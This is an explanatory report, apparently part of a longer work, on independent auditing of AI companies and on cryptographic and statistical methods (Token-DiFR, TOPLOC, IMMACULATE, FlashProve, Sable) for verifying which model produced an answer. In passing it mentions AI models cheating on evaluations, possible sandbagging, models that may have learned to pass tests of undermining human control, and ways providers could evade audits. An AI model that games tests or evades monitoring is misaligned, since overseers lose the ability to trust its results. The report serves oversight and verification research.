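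Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied publicly to the November assessment. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a reasonable defence of secrecy about training methods, but a weaker one for withholding a general statement about how well monitoring works.

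METR was still able to correct a misleading impression because it had access to the private report. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate but also consistent with a much lower estimate, such as 1.2.

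METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

### Money, personal ties and authority

Payment threatens an auditor's independence, because a company can stop hiring an auditor that criticizes it. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for METR to refuse a company's terms. To judge METR's independence, the public also needs to know who its donors are and whether they have stakes in AI companies.

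Social ties may matter more than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the audited firm would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

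METR called the report "far from adequate", which is evidence against the suspicion that it simply approves what Anthropic writes. Gyges has a stronger case about METR's lack of authority. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have a regulator's backing and a bank cannot dismiss them. METR's position depends on Anthropic's continued consent, and METR cannot make the company repair its monitoring. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to help fund such evaluators and protect their access and independence.

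An auditor with legal powers would still lack a clear standard to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make the structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for testing whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the available tests. Two competent auditors could therefore read the same evidence and disagree on whether the risk is "low".

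### What each level of access can establish

An auditor who has a model's weights (the numbers set by training) may know less about a company's monitoring than one who has read its internal reports, so the kinds of access below can't be ranked on a single scale.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How a released model responds to the auditor's own prompts | Unreleased models, internal use and monitoring |
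| Internal documents | Whether the argument holds together and the public version represents it fairly | Whether the documents match what happened |
| Logs, including written reasoning | What models did in the recorded cases, and which of those the monitors missed | Cases that nobody recorded or supplied |
| Weights | Whether test results can be reproduced, and what the model can do after further training | How the company uses and monitors the model |
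| Staff and internal tools | Whether relevant records exist that the company did not offer | Anything the staff do not know or will not disclose |

For the October review, METR had only internal documents. It could follow Anthropic's reasoning but not repeat the measurements, such as the tests of the monitors. Its judgement that the monitoring was weak is still fairly credible, because the examples came from Anthropic, which had little reason to exaggerate its own failures. Its agreement that the risk was low deserves more caution, because a company has a reason to present its models as safe.

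Logs allow stronger conclusions about a model's behaviour. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and revealed many cases of cheating. METR also considered OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, which increased its confidence but were still the company's own statements.

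With the weights, an auditor can rerun a company's tests, train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, and read its activations, although the auditor would first have to validate any probe. Even in the high-access assessment in November, METR relied on interviews and company records and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that reproducing a test may require the weights, EconoTimes reports. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Because companies guard their weights closely and evaluators want to keep their test questions secret so that nobody can train on them, some researchers have tried running audits in sealed hardware that reveals neither.

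## Re-running a sample of a provider's answers

An auditor who holds a model's weights can also re-run answers that a provider has already sent to customers and check whether that model produced them. Customers usually cannot tell which model wrote an answer because, as *Sable* (2026) points out, a hosted language model sends them only text.

A provider can save money by swapping in a smaller model or by quantizing the right one, which means rounding its weights so that each takes up fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Honest mistakes can also make a model's answers worse. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by Moonshot AI of companies that serve its open model Kimi K2. Some services were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called outside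 tools.

Auditors also want to know which version is running, because their findings hold only for the version they tested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of researchers who work on verifying AI, this problem seems solvable with current methods.

### Why an exact replay fails

The obvious check is to run the same prompt through the same model and compare the two answers, but they often differ even when the provider is honest and nobody has deliberately added randomness. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

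*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. The company's researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ, the model is continuing different texts, so everything that follows can differ too.

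The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them depends on how many requests it is processing together. That number changes with the server's load, which a customer can't see. The results also depend on the chip and the software, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model, input and random seed can give different outputs on different GPUs. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied.

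Engineers can remove much of this variation. When Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. With the change, a test with 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026).

Another option is to keep better records instead of changing the software. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced results to the last bit by keeping the same type of chip, exact weights, division of work among chips, software versions and number of requests processed together. Only the last of these changes constantly, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The method failed only for some quantized models whose software adds numbers in whatever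 order they arrive. Cankaya also used an ordinary processor to predict the results of several NVIDIA GPUs, though only for a small model. A provider that kept such records could not blame a mismatch on rounding. Without them, the verifier needs a test that tolerates rounding differences but still catches a substituted model.

### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues built such a test around the random seed, a number from which software generates all its "random" choices. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, chance affects both in the same way, and an honest provider has little freedom in which tokens it returns. Their method, Token-DiFR, works as follows:

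1. The provider generates an answer with the agreed seed. For each possible token i, the software draws a noise value gᵢ from the seed. It then picks the token with the highest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the logit and T is the temperature.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the complete answer into its own trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits at every position in one pass.
3. The verifier regenerates the noise from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
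4. It scores each of the provider's tokens by how far that token's total falls short of the winner's. If both picked the same token, the score is zero.
5. It caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "Queens", 5.2 for "New" and 1.5 for "Boston". If the provider returned "New", the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. "Boston" would score 3.8, which rounding would very rarely explain.

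Feeding the provider's own answer into the model keeps one disagreement from invalidating the rest of the comparison. For example, the verifier predicts token 104 from the provider's first 103 tokens, even if it predicted a different token 103. This also saves money, because a model can typically process finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate it.

In most of the honest set-ups that Karvonen and colleagues tested, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. But versions of the models quantized to 4 bits also matched on 92% or 93% of tokens, so the verifier needs many tokens to tell them from the honest models. The researchers measured how well batches of tokens from altered and honest models could be separated, using AUC (the AUROC used for probes), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, the AUC for detecting 4-bit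 quantization was 0.71 with 10 tokens, 0.98 with 100 and 0.9993 with 300 (about 200 words).

In a simpler check that needs no seed, the verifier measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the reference model. A quantized model tends to write slightly less probable text, but a cheating provider can hide this by lowering the temperature. In a test of this trick with Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler check did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

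Token-DiFR also detected simulated bugs. In one, the software chose at random between the top two candidates for 1% of tokens. Average scores did not reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the rare, large gaps perfectly separated the buggy software from the correct software with 10,000 tokens. Verifiers should therefore compute several summaries of the same scores, which takes almost no extra work.

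Someone still has to decide which differences an honest provider could produce. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same weights on a different serving program, the differences were about as large as those from a mild form of compression. They left those runs out of their main baseline of honest runs. This choice is defensible, but a provider that used the other program in good faith would fail the test.

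### An audit of five public services

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, so no seed was needed, and scored about 500,000 tokens per company. Groq's scores were close to those of the 16-bit original, while SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what SiliconFlow advertised.

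Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more from the reference. For Cerebras and DeepInfra, much of the gap probably came from an older conversation format, which included an older built-in instruction to the model. So the audit showed that these services differed from the reference, but not that their answers were worse. A verifier would need to agree on the format with the provider before treating a high divergence score as evidence of cheating.

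A dishonest provider could also pass this kind of audit by using the proper model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests.

### Comparing activations

Tokens carry little information about the computation that produced them, because two models often choose the same word. The models' activations differ even when the word is the same, but they take too much storage to keep in full.

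An earlier method, TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), keeps only the 128 largest activations in the last layer, once every 32 tokens, and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The verifier recomputes them and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 differ markedly in size. It also has limits for smaller differences. In honest runs on various hardware, at most 28 differed markedly. A short hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same model was small.

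*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text generated for model training on computers that the organisers did not control. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the text. The organisers could check a random sample, reward valid work and penalise invalid work.

Activation-DiFR instead compresses the activations with a matrix of random numbers, P, which both sides generate from a shared seed. The provider computes a fingerprint f = Pa, where a is the list of activations for one token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this might turn 4,096 activations into eight numbers. The verifier computes its own fingerprint the same way and measures the distance between the two. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so activations that are far apart generally have fingerprints that are far apart. Activation-DiFR needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy,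 and it detected 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9997 from only two tokens.

The table shows that model's results on a stricter version of AUC, which considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A value of 0.5 again means guessing.

| Change by the provider | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 2 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
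|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results at 8 bits | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Wrong random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Token-DiFR missed the temperature change here because the honest runs came from several hardware set-ups, which made the baseline more variable. When the verifier used the same set-up as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

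Activation-DiFR cannot detect a wrong seed because it does not check how the provider chose the tokens. TOPLOC has the same gap, and a provider could exploit it by generating the answer with a small model and then running the large one over the finished text to get genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the extra run would cancel the savings. That seems too optimistic, because models process existing text much faster than they generate new text. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, and processing text costs a quarter as much as generating it, the provider would spend only 35% of what honest service costs. Token-DiFR would probably expose this, since the small model's tokens would not match the large model's choices under the seed, so Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR work best together.

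### How many answers to check

A verifier can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If a provider uses a substitute for a share p of its answers, and the verifier checks k random answers and judges each correctly, the chance of catching at least one substitute is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the share is 5%, 100 checks have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, chance of catching at least one. If the share is 1%, the chance with 100 checks falls to 63%, and the verifier needs 299 checks to reach 95%.

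The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of answers, as long as the total is much larger than the sample, so an audit takes a smaller share of a large provider's computing than of a small one's. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 requests of average length would have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. For a service as large as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, this would take about a hundred-thousandth of a day's computing.

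These figures assume that every check is correct. If each check recognises a substitute only 1% of the time, 100 checks have a 5% chance of catching the provider that cheats on 5% of answers. False alarms also add up, as they do for probes. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a 63% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once in 100 checks. The verifier could pool the tokens from all 100 answers into one score, but the 95 honest answers would then dilute the five bad ones, much as averages over all requests hid the misrouted ones at Anthropic.

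The sample also has to be unpredictable. A provider that knew which answers the verifier would check could use the proper model only for those. The provider should therefore commit to all its answers, for instance in a Merkle tree, before the verifier draws the sample. The sample would still miss any answers the provider left out of the commitment.

### IMMACULATE

Most leading models are closed, and their owners will not give the weights to a verifier. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adapts random audits to this case. The provider publishes a commitment to its model at full precision. With every answer, it also sends a commitment to the logits behind each token, or to a compressed record of them, which takes about one kilobyte per token. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals itself only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove to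 the auditor, without revealing the weights, how far the committed logits were from those of the full-precision model.

Guo and colleagues mainly use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two lists of probabilities. If the provider's model gave two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reference gave them 60% and 40%, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.1. Honest rounding seldom produces a distance above 0.1, as the share of tokens above that level shows:

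| Claimed model | Honest, 16-bit | Quantized to 8 bits | Smaller substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% (Llama 3 8B) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% (Qwen3-14B) |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance. In tests with mathematics and general-knowledge questions, this method caught 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, depending on the model and the type of question. It caught only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit versions, which included versions of two further models. The researchers estimated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, but they extrapolated it from only a few thousand requests, using a statistical model of rare events.

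Even a weak test works if the auditor repeats it often enough. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those. Each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would reject a provider only if 3,000 audits in a day raised at least four alarms. The cheating provider would reach that threshold on about 35% of days, so its chance of avoiding rejection for a month would be less than 1 in 100,000.

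Keeping the records reduced the number of tokens the servers could produce by 0.3% to 1%. An audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary one. For a provider that handles a billion requests a day, 3,000 audits a day would add less than 0.3% to the work.

IMMACULATE's prototype produced its proofs inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, although Guo and colleagues present the method as needing no trusted hardware. The method does not need TEEs on the AI chips that serve customers, which is an advantage for companies with older or unusual chips. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the TEE but would require much more computation. Guo and colleagues also say that the method detects providers who bill for more hidden reasoning tokens than the model produced. They give a mathematical argument for this but did not test it.

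As with probes, a commitment does not show that the provider committed to the right model. A provider that committed to a weaker model from the start would pass every audit.

### What the verifier needs

A verifier using Token-DiFR needs the model's weights, the plain text of the prompts and the seed. The method therefore suits open models, or closed ones whose owner trusts an auditor with the weights. A provider can also run it on its own traffic, which might have caught the faulty tokens that Claude produced in 2025.

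The re-run prompts must include any hidden instructions that the provider adds. If the verifier samples real traffic, it reads private conversations. It can avoid this by sending its own prompts, but then the result applies to other customers only if the provider cannot tell the verifier's requests from theirs.

The provider also has to let customers set the seed and disclose how its software picks tokens. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested the method with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft tokens for it to check. They suggest how to extend the method to cover it, but the provider would have to record how it arrived at each token.

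Customers can verify little without the provider's help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, found only one verification method that works without it. The method compares large samples of answers from the service and from the reference weights, and it detected various distortions with a median success rate of 77.4%. For a closed model, a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but not which model is running.

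Random audits work against a provider that cheats to save money, because it has to cheat often to save much. They are poor at finding rare, targeted tampering, just as a random sample of Anthropic's transcripts would probably miss serious incidents if there were only a few. But Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that comparing re-run answers with the originals can flag attempts to smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers.

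## FlashProve: a cryptographic proof of which model answered

Re-running an answer requires the model's weights, which the owners of closed models don't share. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released on 2 November 2026, lets a provider prove that a specific committed model picked a token, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons for such proofs: a routing service may secretly swap in a cheaper model, and an attacker may tamper with a model's output. Anthropic worked with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and had already publicly pledged to build a prototype, as *AViD Workshop 2026* notes.

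FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model and by default checks only one token.

### Checking a product without repeating the work

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product with far less work than it takes to compute it. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, where

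- A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50)

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (2, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

- Br = (5×2 + 6×3, 7×2 + 8×3) = (28, 38)
- A(Br) = (1×28 + 2×38, 3×28 + 4×38) = (104, 236)
- Cr = (19×2 + 22×3, 43×2 + 50×3) = (104, 236)

The results agree, as they must if C is right. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (104, 239) and the check would fail.

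A provider that knew r in advance could change the second row of C from (43, 50) to (46, 48) and still pass, because 46×2 + 48×3 is also 236. The verifier must therefore choose r after the provider has committed to C. If C is wrong, at least one row of the error, C − AB, contains a nonzero number. Whatever the other entries of r are, at most one value of the entry that multiplies this number makes the row's total zero. So if the verifier picks each entry at random from N values, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/N. FlashProve's arithmetic uses 64-bit numbers, and with N = 2⁶⁴ that limit would be about one in 18 billion billion.

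The check saves more work as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 5,000-by-5,000 matrices in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 75 million.

The provider's software can derive r by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far, so nobody has to be online to send it. Any change to C changes the hash, and therefore r, so the provider cannot tailor C to r. Anyone can repeat the check later.

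### From one product to a whole model

The real protocol is more elaborate than Freivalds' check, whose verifier reads all three matrices. Here, one matrix holds secret weights and the other two hold intermediate results too large to send. A model also performs operations other than matrix multiplication. *Sable*, which presents a closely related system from the company MoonMath.ai, explains how such proofs handle these problems.

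Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. For example, a weight of 0.37 times an activation of 2.41 is about 0.892. The integer version might store the weight as 24, in units of 1/64, and the activation as 39, in units of 1/16. Their product is 936 in units of 1/1,024, or about 0.914. The rounding loses some accuracy, but integers add up to the same total in whatever order a chip adds them, so every computer that does the calculation correctly gets exactly the same result.

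For steps such as exponentials, which aren't additions or multiplications, the integer version looks up the answer in a fixed table. The provider then has to prove that every answer it used is in the table. Sable's method works roughly like this. Take a table of squares in which the entries 11, 24 and 39 stand for 1² = 1, 2² = 4 and 3² = 9, and a model that looked up 24, 39 and 24. The provider commits to these three values and to a count for each entry: 0, 2 and 1. The verifier picks a random number Z, say 40, and calculates two sums:

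- Over the lookups, 1/(Z − value) adds up to 1/16 + 1/1 + 1/16 = 1.125.
- Over the table, count/(Z − entry) adds up to 0/29 + 2/16 + 1/1 = 1.125.

If the provider had substituted 25 (2² = 5) for one of the lookups, the sum over the lookups would be about 1.129. Whatever counts it had fixed in advance, the two sums would agree at most at a few values of Z. Sable's proof for a sequence of 4,096 tokens covers about 108 billion lookups.

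The verifier can also multiply from the left to avoid sending whole matrices. With s = (1, 2), the single number s(Cr) must equal (sA)(Br), and in the example both are 576. Sable then shrinks this sum through several rounds of random challenges, until only a claim about one random combination of the numbers in each matrix remains. If the matrix contains weights, the provider proves the claim against its commitment. If it contains intermediate results, the claim is reduced to one about the step that produced them, and this repeats back through the layers to the prompt.

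The commitment must make it hard to cheat on even one weight. FlashProve and Sable both use Reed–Solomon codes, which treat the data as a polynomial and record its values at extra points. For example, the weights 3 and 1 could become the line 3 + x, with the values 3, 4, 5 and 6 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Changing the second weight from 1 to 2 gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, so one altered weight changes three of the four recorded values. The provider puts the values in a Merkle tree, and the verifier checks random positions in it, which is likely to detect such a widespread change. FlashProve also adds randomness to the commitment, so the values a verifier sees reveal nothing about the weights.

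### Speed, size and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion parameters, using a version that a third party had quantized to 4 bits. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token uses only about 16 billion of those parameters, and the work of proving grows with that smaller number.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, produces proofs at about 110 tokens per second when it processes 24 requests together. A batch of that size, with 1,024 tokens per request, takes about 221 seconds, or nine seconds of GPU time per request. A request on its own takes about a minute. With 64 requests the speed rises only slightly, to 123 tokens per second, and FlashProve's performance guide lists that batch size as unreliable on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip doesn't need to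 hold the whole model, because the software loads the weights in layer-sized pieces from about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

The proof for one request is about 18.8 megabytes. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and about 21 seconds on one. An ordinary laptop could therefore probably check a proof, but few people would wait 20 seconds to verify a chatbot's answer. A program checking thousands of answers would need many processors.

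FlashProve is much faster than earlier systems. zkLLM (2024) took up to 15 minutes per proof for models of up to 13 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. That is roughly 5,700 times as long per token as FlashProve takes, though the hardware may have differed.

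Proving still takes much more computation than answering. Anthropic's baseline was an 8-bit version of Maverick running on eight H100s with vLLM. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long across runs and 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a rival proposal, describes the baseline as the time vLLM takes to process a prompt. Models process text faster than they generate it, so the ratio would be lower if proving were compared with generating an answer.

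A service that handled a billion 1,024-token requests a day would need about 107,000 H100s just to prove every one. Proving one request in 1,000 would add at most 7% to 9% to the GPU time. As with re-running answers, a random sample of that size would catch a provider that often substitutes a cheaper model.

The provider also has to prepare the commitment, which takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads 6.5 megabytes of it once. One commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, because the randomness that hides the weights runs out. The provider then has to make a new commitment, and verifiers would need some evidence that it contains the same weights as the old one.

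### What one proof shows

A default FlashProve proof checks only one token, as *Sable* explains in comparing the two systems, although news reports described FlashProve as a way to check that a reply came from a particular model. The proof shows that the integer version of the committed model ranks this token highest after the text in a window of 1,024 tokens. It doesn't show that the model wrote that text, so a provider could let a cheaper model write 300 tokens of an answer and then prove only the next one. Proving all 300 this way would take 300 proofs, or 45 minutes of GPU time at nine seconds each.

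FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but it doesn't require each token to be the model's top choice. This setting is more useful for customers. It proves less as the standard gets looser, because a cheaper model could have picked any of the extra tokens allowed.

Neither setting checks random sampling. Most chat services choose among likely tokens at random, and a provider could bias those choices, for instance towards a sponsor's product whenever its name was already a plausible next word. Token-DiFR, a test that takes less computation but requires the verifier to hold the weights, checks the sampling by fixing the random seed. A shortened reply also passes FlashProve's check, since the verifier cannot distinguish it from one that was meant to be short.

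The integer model doesn't always agree with the original either. On two sets of text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Some of this difference probably comes from the 4-bit weights, since quantization had a similar effect in the tests of Token-DiFR.

The disagreements matter more in longer answers. If the two models differ at 6.8% of positions, and independently at each, they agree on 100 consecutive tokens less than once in 1,000 times. Strict proofs from the integer model would therefore rarely match long answers from the 16-bit model, so a provider has to serve the integer model or rely on the looser standard. Anthropic didn't test the integer model on any task benchmark, so it is unclear whether its answers are worse, or by how much.

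A proof also doesn't show that the committed model is the advertised one. Outside evaluators could solve much of this problem by asking for proofs during their tests. Their results would then apply to a specific commitment, and customers could check that their own answers come with the same commitment. The evaluators would not need the weights, and it would not matter what the provider called the model. This seems the most practical of the uses Anthropic has in mind, because a few thousand proofs might be enough.

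Anthropic also hopes such proofs could help regulators verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, for instance by confirming that a data centre's chips are serving approved models. FlashProve alone would not be enough for this, because a proof shows that somebody with the committed weights did a calculation, but not when they did it, which chips they used, or what else those chips were doing.

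### What the Lean proofs cover

Claude helped to build FlashProve, and because its choices can be hard to audit, the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean proofs cover three properties of the protocol:

- Completeness: the verifier accepts an honest provider's proof.
- Soundness: a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing.
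- Zero knowledge: the proof keeps the weights hidden.

The release includes two programs for checking proofs. One runs in Lean and is slow, but the team proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is for everyday use. It agreed with the Lean program on every test proof, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the two always agree. Someone with a lot at stake, such as a court, could run the Lean program.

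The program that produces the proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the provider's weights, for example if the program reused random numbers that should mask them. A laboratory whose weights are worth billions of dollars may reasonably want more than tests before it runs FlashProve on its best model.

Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them, and the release includes an interactive visualiser to help. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the integer function in the theorem faithfully represents Maverick. Constantin reports that Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

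### Sable: whole replies, but no secrecy

Sable proves much of what FlashProve leaves out. A proof covers every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop, so a provider cannot cut an answer short to save money. It also covers random sampling, with a seed that the provider cannot choose. The customer sends a random number with the prompt, and the seed is a hash of that number, the commitment, the prompt and the settings. A provider could still refuse to answer until it got a seed it liked, so *Sable* suggests that customers count refusals.

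Checking every token adds little work because, as in Token-DiFR, a single pass over the finished reply is enough. Sable does its arithmetic modulo 2,130,706,433, which means that numbers return to zero when they reach that value. This makes it fast, but a provider could change a result by exactly 2,130,706,433 and still satisfy the equations. Sable therefore also proves that no number in the calculation gets large enough to wrap around.

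On one workstation-class Nvidia GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds, which costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices. In the timed runs, only the last 16 tokens were the model's answer and the rest were the prompt, but the split hardly affects the cost. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model. It takes about 90 times as long as running an 8-bit version on a standard server program, an overhead close to FlashProve's. Per parameter and token, zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable.

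| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters (about 16 billion per token) | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | One by default, or all by a looser standard | All generated tokens |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Covered |
| Weights stay hidden | Yes | No |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
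| Time to check on one CPU core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |

Sable's main weakness is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals encoded weights at random positions, and after about 19,000 proofs a customer could reconstruct the whole model. The system therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. One advantage of public weights is that anyone can use them to recompute the commitment and confirm that it belongs to the right model. Without zero knowledge, the verifier must also see the complete text the model received, including any instructions the provider added. Sable's developers plan to add zero knowledge by using a further proof to show that the verifier's checks succeeded, but so far they have built only the first component.

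The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, a worse match than FlashProve's, though on a different model. Task results suggest that such mismatches can be fairly harmless, since two models can often choose different words and still give equally good answers. The integer versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

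A few inputs push a number outside the range that the integer version allows, and then no proof is possible. The customer can confirm the failure by repeating the calculation if the weights are public, but would have to trust the provider if they are secret.

### The objection that providers don't run integer models

Song, an independent researcher, objects that proofs like FlashProve's cover an integer version of the model, not the one the provider actually runs. Commercial services use 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point numbers and heavily tuned software. The two models diverge over a long answer or when two tokens are almost tied, and an honest provider then has no valid proof to offer.

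These failures could also leak secrets. Whether a proof exists for an answer depends on numbers inside the model, so an attacker could send many prompts, note which answers come back without a proof, and learn something about the weights or the hidden instructions. Song argues that any failure rate above zero leaks some information after enough requests.

Sable's developers propose that providers avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to everyone. But this somewhat reduces accuracy and speed. Their integer server took 1.86 seconds for a job that a standard 8-bit server did in about 1.06. Providers compete on price and response times, and few would accept such a slowdown to make proofs possible. Song's objection is therefore strong as a prediction about adoption, though it doesn't identify a flaw in the mathematics.

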